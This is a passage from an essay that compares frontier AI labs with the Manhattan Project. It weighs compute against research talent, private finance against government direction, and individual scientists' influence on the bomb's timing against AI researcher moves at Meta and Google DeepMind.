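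In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took Kaplan's statement as bad news for treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips, since smaller groups might be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. That seems right, and because Kaplan said only "most," the statement doesn't tell us how much computing power the very best model took to train.

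Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure algorithmic progress directly. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that

*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

where *k* is how much capability extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation came in several sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, so the differences within it came from compute. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

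*e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6*

Ho and colleagues warn that the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The estimated factor is 4 from the Llama 2 models and 20 from the Llama 3.1 models, and nobody knows why the estimates differ so much.

By the same figures, frontier models improved by about 0.55 points a year on this scale. Better methods would have produced about 0.3 points of that even if labs had bought no extra compute. That is slightly more than half, though the share could be as low as a fifth or as high as nine tenths. This range is consistent with Kaplan's claim that methods dominated, but does not prove it.

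Kaplan's article also compares OpenAI's models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison in detail. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning, the method behind o1 and o3, had evidently improved the models more than better pretraining did.

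The result can't be credited to ideas alone, because reinforcement learning also uses compute. The index also combines results from different test setups (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026), so small differences in score mean little.

Some methods also become more valuable as a lab spends more on computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Tom Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. A method might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large run four times as efficient. If a lab discovers the method and then buys far more chips, the researchers get credit for a gain that depended mostly on the chips.

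Davidson expects the distortion to be small when companies measure progress over short periods. In one of his examples, an apparent threefold gain in a year shrinks to 2.5-fold once he holds compute constant. The distortion could be much larger over a decade.

### Whether researchers matter more when compute is for sale

The ability to buy computing power could plausibly make top researchers either more or less important. If every serious competitor can buy similar chips, the company with the best methods should come first, so the people who find those methods matter more. But if progress mainly follows spending, a company that loses its best people can make up for it by buying more chips.

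Better methods may decide which company leads without changing the pace of the field much, since competitors with similar chips can test similar ideas.

The figures on algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how much of a lead extra compute buys. Suppose that two labs have equally good methods, but one has less compute. It can match the other's current model once methods have improved enough to make up the difference:

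*delay in years = ln(ratio of compute) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)*

With a fifth of the leader's compute and sixfold gains each year, the smaller lab would be about 11 months behind. A lab that is catching up may gain faster. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an expected gain of about twentyfold a year, with a range from twofold to two hundredfold. At twentyfold, the delay would be about six and a half months.

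China has about a fifth as much computing power as the United States, and its best open-weight model was six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. The close match between the computing gap and the lag is probably a coincidence, since national totals are a poor guide to individual labs and the estimates are uncertain. Still, it suggests that a shortage of chips could explain much of the Chinese companies' lag, even if they have no shortage of talented people.

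How far chips can replace researchers is harder to say. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a shortage of either one holds back the other. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the chips are wasted if nobody has a good idea to test. Tadepalli uses a simple model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45*

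Suppose a lab's best few hundred people do half of its effective research, and all of them leave. Progress falls to 0.5^0.55, or about 68% of its old rate. To restore the old rate, the lab would need about 2.3 times as much research compute. Anthropic's total spending on compute grows about fourfold a year, so if its research budget grew equally fast, it would have that much in seven months. Under these assumptions, losing half the research labour would be a serious setback, but the lab could make up for it fairly quickly by buying more compute.

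The idea of "effective research" is the weak point. The formula treats labour as a quantity, which implies that enough ordinary researchers, human or AI, can always replace a few exceptional ones. But more technicians could not have replaced von Neumann at Los Alamos. If only a lab's best people can tell which experiments are worth running, the lab will mostly use extra chips to run more bad experiments.

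METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced some evidence on the other side. It estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more research compute to supply its AI-assisted researchers, and that counting those chips cuts AI's share to less than half. If so, a good part of the recent acceleration came from computing power, which any well-funded competitor can buy.

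Chips can also move between companies. If Anthropic or OpenAI lost its best researchers, it could rent its idle chips to the company that hired them, and the researchers could continue their work on much the same equipment. Scientists who left Los Alamos had no other plant like Oak Ridge to supply them with enriched uranium.

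## Government orders and commercial incentives

Scientists who left Los Alamos could not take their work elsewhere because the US government owned the plants, funded the project and was the only customer for a bomb. AI researchers work for several competing companies that have to attract investors and sell products. This difference affects the fifth condition for an elite group's importance, which was that one authority chose the goal and kept paying for it.

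### How Roosevelt and Groves directed the work

Roosevelt made the first large decision on October 9, 1941, after Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research, described the British results at the White House. Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost. Bush needed separate permission to build plants, which Roosevelt gave in 1942. Roosevelt had favoured the work since 1939, but his support achieved little until the officials below him changed their minds. Ord lists both Bush and Briggs among the people who had held the work back.

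Congress paid for the bomb through the Army's budget, but only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war contracts, asked about the project's plants. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked Truman to drop the matter, and Truman did.

Money alone could not get Groves what he needed, because factories in 1942 had more military orders than they could fill. The War Production Board ranked the orders, and a project with a low rating waited behind ships and tanks for steel and motors. Within days of taking charge, Groves brought the board's head, Donald Nelson, a letter to sign that would let the project give its orders the top rating, AAA, whenever necessary. Nelson refused until Groves threatened to tell Roosevelt that the board was blocking the work. The Treasury later lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes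 of silver for the magnets at Oak Ridge because copper was scarce.

Private companies still did most of the building. DuPont built and ran Hanford, Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and a subsidiary of Kodak ran the electromagnetic one. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering from the First World War, charged only its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

These companies contributed ideas as well as labour. The physicists' reactor design had about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers insisted on leaving room for 2,004. In September 1944 the first large reactor shut down because of poisoning, the problem that the Smyth Report later revealed. Operators got it running properly by filling the extra channels. Companies built much of the bomb, as they have much of AI, but in the 1940s the government chose the product and bought all of it.

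A single goal also made it easier to change course. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from Hanford's reactors would fizzle in a gun-type bomb, and Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion within weeks. The laboratory had no existing product to protect or customers to satisfy.

### The V-2 rocket

A government can also give an excellent team a poor goal. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and Wernher von Braun's engineers had to solve propulsion and steering problems that nobody had solved before. The missile flew successfully in October 1942. Hitler gave it top priority the following July, after von Braun showed him a film of a launch.

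By Ord's account, Germany spent more on the V-2 than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. The historian Michael Neufeld estimated the V-2's cost at about half a billion dollars at the time, roughly a quarter of the Manhattan Project's. Because Germany's economy was smaller, even the lower figure was a burden comparable to that of the Manhattan Project on the United States.

For that money, the German army got a rocket that could carry about a tonne of ordinary explosive to a city. It fired some 3,000 of them, with warheads totalling around 3,000 tonnes. British bombers dropped more than that on Dortmund in a single day in March 1945. The rockets killed several thousand people, and probably even more prisoners died making them.

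The V-2's engineers could prove that it worked by launching it, but a test like that doesn't show whether a weapon was worth building.

Germany's physicists might have made better use of the money spent on the V-2, which Ord takes as evidence that Germany had enough industry for a bomb program. In April 1942 they ran a reactor experiment that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Werner Heisenberg recognised after the war that they could have argued for a much larger program at that point, but had not. A larger program might still have failed, because so many of Germany's best physicists had left and Allied bombers could have attacked the plants. Still, the rocket engineers and the physicists were both elite groups, and the government's choice between them greatly affected what each achieved.

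The Soviet government gave its physicists enormous resources but less say over the bomb's design. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who took charge of the project in 1945, had them copy the stolen American implosion design for their first test because it had already worked. They had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951.

### Investors, customers and staff

The executives of a frontier AI lab choose its goal themselves rather than taking it from an official. They choose one that investors will support, and they keep that support by showing that customers will pay for the results.

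Anthropic has published the fullest accounts because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026) and $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Its sales rose from a rate of about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, 2026) to $81 billion a year by November 2026 (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

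Investors have supplied even more. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately in May, at a valuation of $965 billion. Its initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised in June. Anthropic's two rounds together raised more than three times the bomb program's inflation-adjusted cost.

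OpenAI has not gone public, but its 2025 accounts reached the press. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, so it spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned. Nearly half of the spending went to Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest compute supplier and a major shareholder. The funding round OpenAI was seeking in September would have valued it at roughly $1.4 trillion.

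Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in spending commitments before its share sale, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is about eleven years of revenue at November's rate, so the company needs to keep growing. Ehsan notes that it warned investors its growth might slow sharply.

Customers' preferences affect which research gets done. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's commercial lead in June largely to its early focus on businesses. Businesses pay well for programming, so labs have good reason to assign researchers to it. This may speed up the whole field, because labs use the same models to write their own research code. But product deadlines and serving customers take staff and chips away from experiments that might produce results only years later.

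Some executives would like less of this pressure. Basu reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was still seeking money from private investors.

Labs also compete for researchers, often by giving them shares. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*). Shares encourage people to stay until a company goes public, but afterwards some may be rich enough to leave.

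Private finance also gives unhappy researchers a choice the wartime physicists lacked. When Szilard thought the American work was moving too slowly, he could only lobby the government. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues, found investors and started Anthropic in 2021. Five years later their company had the highest-rated model. A small group therefore doesn't need an official's permission to change which companies are at the frontier.

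### Progress without a full theory or a finish line

Martin and Halina point out that by 1942 the bomb's designers could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. The designers had to work out how to pack enough of a certain kind of atom into a small enough space, and after the first test nobody doubted that they had done it.

This account is right about the principles but makes the numbers sound more settled than they were. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of a pound or two was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. The physicists could conclude from theory that some manageable amount would explode, which was enough to justify a program, but they needed years of measurement to learn how much.

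AI companies have no theory that can tell them in advance what a new model will be able to do. They rely on patterns in past results. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, changed with the compute used for training. They found that, when a developer spends the compute efficiently,

*loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)*

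so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. OpenAI later used a similar curve to forecast GPT-4's loss from training runs that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company can therefore predict something about a very expensive run before paying for it. The prediction is limited, because models with almost the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o3 did.

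Martin and Halina thought a crash program would need settled principles. AI still lacks them, but measured patterns have been enough to persuade investors and produce rapid progress.

Their point about a defined problem also needs updating. They accepted that narrow systems, such as a chess program, had clear tests of success, but regarded each as a separate project. Labs now use reinforcement learning to train a single model on many kinds of problem whose answers software can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests or constructing valid formal proofs. Where such checks exist, a lab can try many methods and keep whichever scores best, so steady effort can replace some rare insight. Choosing a promising line of research has no such check, so it still depends more on good judgement.

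General AI remains as hard to define as it was in 2019. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks people who want America to lead in AI which capabilities they mean, by how much it should lead and for how long. Franzen writes that Anthropic's plans for Claude include millions of autonomous collaborators working on assignments that last for weeks. That describes a large market, but nobody could say exactly when the company had reached it. Many Los Alamos scientists went back to their universities once the bomb worked, but a lab that releases the best AI model has to start on the next one because its lead may last only a month or two.

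### Adam Tooze's argument about private finance

Tooze's claim that political economy separates AI from the Manhattan Project allows for the role of business interests in the nuclear arms race. His October 2026 *Financial Times* column, which the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of that money went to private contractors, who tried to keep the government worried enough to continue the spending.

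The government created the Manhattan Project, which Tooze regards as the model of state industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, after research spending had shifted from the public to the private sector. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street for funding as the race became more expensive.

Tooze thinks commercial AI development puts people with huge conflicts of interest in charge. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and asked for rules to slow the technology down, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect their own businesses. Nobody could suspect the bomb scientists who objected to using their weapon of the same motive, since they owned no part of it.

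The argument is strongest on the cost of stopping. Roosevelt could have ended the bomb project and lost only the money already spent on it. If Anthropic stopped for a year, it would lose sales but still owe money for compute and equipment. A government that ordered every lab to stop would also have to worry about the stock market and the pensions invested in it.

Private finance also affects the pace of AI development, and a fall in the markets might delay it more than the departure of any single team. When one lab loses its best team, a close rival limits the delay, but a loss of confidence among investors could slow most labs at once. The Straits Times reported growing nervousness about the sums going into AI just before Anthropic's share sale. Google and Meta could carry on longer than the others because they make large profits from advertising.

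### Government action since late 2025

One reply to Tooze is that the government is now taking control of AI, whoever pays for it. The technology analyst David Linthicum similarly told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene.

The Genesis Mission looks most like the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order combines federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated laboratory equipment to work on problems such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The Energy Department runs the mission, and its laboratories supply much of the data and many of the scientists. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, which contribute models, chips and cloud computing.

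Li (2025), in *America's Genesis Mission*, doubts that so many bodies will cooperate smoothly or share their data and intellectual property. Li also notes that the administration launched the mission while cutting federal research funding. Li works at a Chinese institute with ties to the state and has some reason to be dismissive, but both difficulties are real. The mission mainly applies AI to science and gives the Energy Department no authority over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next.

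In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give officials access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. According to Fortune, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the decision. The models were available again on July 1.

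OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that companies now faced a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check how officials decide which models are safe enough.

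The withdrawal kept the models from customers for 19 days, but it does not seem to have slowed Anthropic's research much. By early September the company had released a better model, Claude Fable 5.1.

The White House Accord of September 29 relies on promises. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, though the text mentions possible future laws. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

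Under the accord, the six companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Reuters gives January 31, 2027, as the deadline for the minimum standards. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they create no legal penalty for one that hasn't.

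### Funding, buying, licensing and commanding

Much of the argument over whether the government has taken control of AI comes from treating several powers as one. A single government held all the powers that mattered in the Manhattan Project, but in AI the government holds only some of them, and to different degrees.

| Power | Manhattan Project | US government and frontier AI labs in late 2026 |
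|---|---|---|
| Funding (paying for research and construction) | The government paid for nearly everything | Investors and customers pay for most of it |
| Buying (being a customer for the product) | The government was the only customer | Federal agencies are one group of customers among many |
| Licensing (deciding whether a company may release a product) | Nothing went on sale | No general licensing law exists, but officials have blocked one release and limited another |
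| Commanding (setting the goal and assigning people and materials) | Roosevelt and Groves did this | Companies choose their own research |

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude tested the government's power as a buyer. In early 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and in March government lawyers told a court that the company was an "unacceptable risk to national security" (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*). By June the Department of War had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune. Yet Anthropic's sales grew about ninefold between the end of 2025 and November. By contrast, no one else could have paid for Hanford if the Army had stopped buying atomic bombs in 1944.

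The government has more control over releases. An order covering every leading lab could delay public access to new models, even if the labs have close rivals. But officials have used this power only briefly, and Gibbons notes that company heads still decide whether to release models. A lab can also keep training and using a model it isn't allowed to sell. If AI systems increasingly do the research, restrictions on sales may have little effect on how fast labs improve them.

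The government has not used anything like Groves's authority over people and materials. In late 2026, the National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, rather than ordering them to. A president could go further with the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require companies to fill its orders first. The DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI is one of the priority ratings used under that act. Such an order could give one project priority for chips, much as Groves's letter did for steel, but it would not keep researchers at a company or determine which ideas they try.

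Martin and Halina suggested in 2019 that AI had more in common with the electrical grid than with the bomb. Private companies built the first grids piecemeal, and governments had to regulate them before they could work on a large scale. The events of 2026 are closer to the grid's history than to the bomb's, because the government has begun to set conditions on an industry that it neither created nor mainly funds.

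### China's private labs and state guidance

China's leading labs are mostly private too. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded and funded DeepSeek, and Alibaba funds its models from its own business. The labs also need customers and staff, and they choose most of their own research.

The Chinese government regulates releases more openly than the American one. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Officials also influence what the labs can buy. According to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told large technology companies in September 2025 to stop ordering one of Nvidia's chips. The order helped Chinese chipmakers but left the labs with fewer options.

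China's main AI plan, the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, sets goals for using the technology. It calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption in important areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are for factories, hospitals and offices, and a lab could help meet them without building the world's best model. The government could still push its labs toward a single project if it decided that building the most advanced models was worthwhile, and it has more ways than Washington to make the labs cooperate.

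## How much small groups of scientists changed the pace

All five conditions that made the wartime scientists so important are weaker in AI. The comparison also assumes that a few people changed how soon a working bomb arrived. Ord thinks they did, and that some individuals may have moved the date by a year or more. Testing this means guessing what would have happened without them, and the wartime records are detailed enough to make some guesses much better than others.

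### The MAUD report and Oliphant's visit

By Ord's account, Lyman Briggs kept the MAUD report from American scientists for five months, until Mark Oliphant's visit forced him to share it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reproduces the US Energy Department's official history, tells a more crowded story. The main events came in this order:

1. Early in 1941, Ernest Lawrence complained to Vannevar Bush about the Uranium Committee. Bush made Lawrence an adviser to Briggs, which quickly produced money for plutonium research at Berkeley, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the program.
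2. In July, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in war research, received a draft of the MAUD report through an American office in London. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. The two men added Fermi and the chemist Harold Urey to the committee and ordered another review, partly to check the British results.
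3. In August, Oliphant found that Briggs had put the reports in a safe. Oliphant went on to Berkeley and briefed Lawrence, with Oppenheimer in the room, according to the Nuclear Museum.
4. In September, Conant dropped his doubts and argued for going in "with everything we've got".
5. Bush briefed Roosevelt on October 9. The review confirmed the main British conclusions on November 6, and Roosevelt approved them in a handwritten note on January 19, 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* gives these dates.

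Briggs had a copy of the British report in his safe, but Bush, who could take the matter to the president, had read its findings before Oliphant arrived and had already ordered the review that confirmed them. (Ord's five months may include earlier British papers, since the draft report was only about a month old in August.) Without Oliphant, Bush would probably still have had that confirmation by early 1942, when the country was newly at war. Oliphant may have saved a few weeks or months, mostly by giving Lawrence better arguments. Szilard later said that Congress should create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give Oliphant the first one.

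Taking away all the British work makes a much bigger difference. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) notes that by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that bombs were possible but unlikely to arrive soon. If that conclusion had stood, he thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. He gives much less weight to Einstein's letter, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission and the committee that followed the letter persuaded nobody to build a bomb.

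Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls changed the pace with the calculation that started the British work, but Britain, their adopted country, could not use the result in time. *Churchill's Bomb*, a London Review of Books review of Graham Farmelo's history, counts Britain's failure to turn its lead in theory into a weapons program among the country's main wartime failures.

Briggs is probably better evidence than Oliphant that one person can change the pace of a field. He was a cautious administrator in charge of the only American program, which for two years did not consider the kind of uranium bomb that would work. Several AI labs compete today, so a slow manager at one of them would mainly help the others.

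### The scientists behind implosion

Ord considers three people essential to implosion: John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. None of them came up with the idea. Seth Neddermeyer proposed working on it at Los Alamos in 1943 and got a small group to try it, but their explosions shattered the metal instead of bringing it together evenly.

Von Neumann visited late that year and suggested using far more explosive. The metal would then collapse too fast to react early, and the pressure would squeeze its atoms closer together, so fewer neutrons would escape and the bomb would need less plutonium. This insight "galvanized" the laboratory, according to *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*, an anniversary article about Los Alamos. In January 1944, Conant recruited Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who ran the government's explosives research. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion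 System* (2021) recounts that Kistiakowsky replaced Neddermeyer as head of the implosion work within six months. According to Atomic Archive, Neddermeyer did not get along with William Parsons, the Navy captain above him.

When measurements in 1944 ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb, Los Alamos already had an implosion program and the country's leading explosives expert. The British physicist James Tuck contributed another essential part, the explosive lens. It bends a blast wave as a glass lens bends light, so that the wave reaches the whole surface of the plutonium at the same moment.

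Teller is the weakest of Ord's three examples. Chadwick and Chadwick (2021), in *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?*, drew on patents, progress reports and interview tapes in the Los Alamos archives. Teller shared von Neumann's insight about compression, but in June 1944 Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe moved him from the implosion calculations to the hydrogen bomb, and Peierls, newly arrived from Britain, took over. Bethe later wrote that it had been "impossible to find a competent senior theoretical physicist" for the job without crippling other work, which is direct evidence that the project was short of such people.

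The calculations were still worrying because a hollow shell of plutonium tended to collapse unevenly. In September 1944 Robert Christy, a physicist in Peierls's group, proposed a solid ball. It was less efficient, and Christy called it "the worst implosion you could design", but a ball with no hole in the middle had little room to deform. Conant said this was the first time he had really believed the bomb would work. The laboratory needed months to check the idea because each calculation on its IBM machines took almost a month. It settled on the design early in 1945 and tested it in July.

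In a 1986 interview, Peierls said he did not know whether anyone else would have thought of the solid ball. He believed further work could probably have reduced the doubts about the hollow shell, but that the scientists would still have gone into the test less confident.

Ord says the plutonium bomb would probably have come months later without these people. The uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima would not have been delayed, because it did not use implosion. According to Atomic Archive, it was on course for Groves's deadline of August 1, 1945. But without implosion the United States would have had about a third as many bombs. Ord cites estimates from just after the war that it could make six uranium bombs and 10 to 12 plutonium bombs a year. By paying for both kinds, Groves had made sure that a failure of the implosion team would not leave the United States without a weapon that summer.

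The archives also show that Ord's list of three is too short, since Neddermeyer, Tuck, Peierls and Christy each contributed something the others had not. This makes each person look less decisive, but it supports the idea that gathering a few dozen such people in one laboratory mattered a great deal.

### Groves and Oppenheimer as managers

Groves's appointment in September 1942 allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Colonel James Marshall, who had run the Army's part of the work since June, had put off buying the land at Oak Ridge and had failed to get the top priority rating for supplies. Groves settled both matters within days of taking over.

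Sir James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the Manhattan Project, insisted that it would never have succeeded without General Groves. Teller tells the story in a passage from his introduction to Groves's memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *He very often managed to ignore complexity*. When Teller spoke unkindly of Groves at dinner, Chadwick, usually a very quiet man, made this point over and over. The story is more convincing because Teller disliked Groves and Chadwick knew that Groves disliked the British.

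Without Groves, the Army would have found another officer, and "never" is surely too strong. But the factories determined when the uranium bomb was ready, so losing a few months on each big decision about them would have delayed it. Groves therefore probably did more to speed up the Hiroshima bomb than any scientist at Los Alamos.

Groves took a risk in choosing Oppenheimer, who had almost no administrative experience and no Nobel Prize. In Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025), another extract from the memoir, Groves recalls that nobody he consulted showed much enthusiasm for the choice. Lawrence was the obvious alternative, but Groves could not spare him from the work on uranium separation.

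In a letter to Physics Today, *Oppie's Colleagues Affirm His Leadership in Manhattan Project* (2000), Bethe and Christy explain what Oppenheimer did well. A governing board of about ten people made the scientific decisions. A council of about 60 reported successes and problems, and a regular colloquium kept some 300 informed, so people in one part of the laboratory could suggest solutions to another part's problems. Groves had wanted to keep each group from knowing what the others were doing. Oppenheimer also set up groups to look for anything that might prevent an explosion, and one of them discovered why plutonium would fizzle in a gun-type bomb.

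Bethe and Christy were Oppenheimer's friends, and Christy had been his student, but their account is specific enough to be useful. A different director might have given in to Groves on secrecy or found the plutonium problem later. As with implosion, that would have threatened the plutonium bomb much more than the uranium one.

*General Groves invented the Atomic Bomb, not Oppenheimer* (Anker, 2025) argues that the government promoted Oppenheimer after the war as an attractive face for a terrible weapon. Anker notes that Oppenheimer earned $10,000 a year while DuPont's Roger Williams earned $26,400, but this mostly shows that DuPont paid better than a university. Anker is more persuasive about the Smyth Report, which was the only detailed account available, sold 127,000 copies in its first eight printings and put physicists at the center of the story. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg,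 1995) likewise treats the scientists' work as one of many critical parts of the project.

### Who gets onto a list of influential people

Ord ends his account of individuals with a list of the most influential, and warns that it favours people whose actions were easy to observe and whose effects turned out to be large. Only four of the 16 entries, those for Fermi, McMillan, Lawrence and Kistiakowsky, credit scientific or technical work. The other 12 are for people who won support for the bomb or delayed it, managed the work, passed on secrets, or made political decisions.

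The omissions are just as informative. Von Neumann is missing, although Ord thinks implosion depended on him, and so are Frisch and Peierls. DuPont's engineers are missing too, although their extra fuel channels saved the Hanford reactor from a problem nobody had predicted. Spotting an error or allowing for one can save as much time as a discovery, but people rarely become famous for it.

A list like this also leaves out people who were right and had no effect. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium nuclei might be splitting, more than four years before Otto Hahn's discovery. She offered no proof, and nobody followed it up. If another laboratory had tested the idea, she might now head the list.

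### Meta's hiring drive

AI researchers change employers publicly, so it should be easier to see what happens when a company gains or loses them. Meta is the most expensive example. Its Llama 4 models disappointed users in spring 2025, and critics alleged that the training data had included answers to the tests used to evaluate them.

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In July, Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs.

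Some recruits soon left, though early reports exaggerated this. Meta told The Verge in August 2025 that only one active member of its core team had left, and that two others reported to have left had never started (*What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*).

The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, ten months after Wang arrived. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was competitive with the leading models on many of Meta's published tests but did not beat them in every area. In November, the laboratory's Muse Wonder still trailed Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, 44 to 65. The stronger Muse Wonder Full had no score but was probably closer.

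Meta therefore recovered from a bad year without taking the lead. It is hard to say how much the people hired at those salaries contributed. They inherited one of the world's largest collections of AI chips, along with Meta's data, software and engineers, and Meta changed its management at the same time. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes internal politics and early research problems that may have held the team back. Meta also hired them right after its worst model, so the next one was likely to look better whoever built it.

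### Departures from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind had the opposite problem. Nolan lists the main departures of 2026:

- David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left early in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence.
- Noam Shazeer, co-leader of the Gemini models, went to OpenAI in June.
- John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move. Two AlphaFold colleagues followed him.
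- Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. On the same day, Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of the lab.

Zeki Data's figures suggest a broader change. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the number of hires per departure was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. DeepMind was still growing even at the lower ratio, and a new graduate counts the same as a Nobel laureate in these ratios.

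Google's models did fall behind that summer, but the dates make it hard to blame the departures. Most of the work on the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro should have been finished before Shazeer left, and the model was already late when Dean's group went. Gemini 4 Carbon brought Google back near the top in October, but it must have used work by some of the people who had left, so it doesn't prove that Google could manage without them. Any lasting damage may appear only in models released in 2027.

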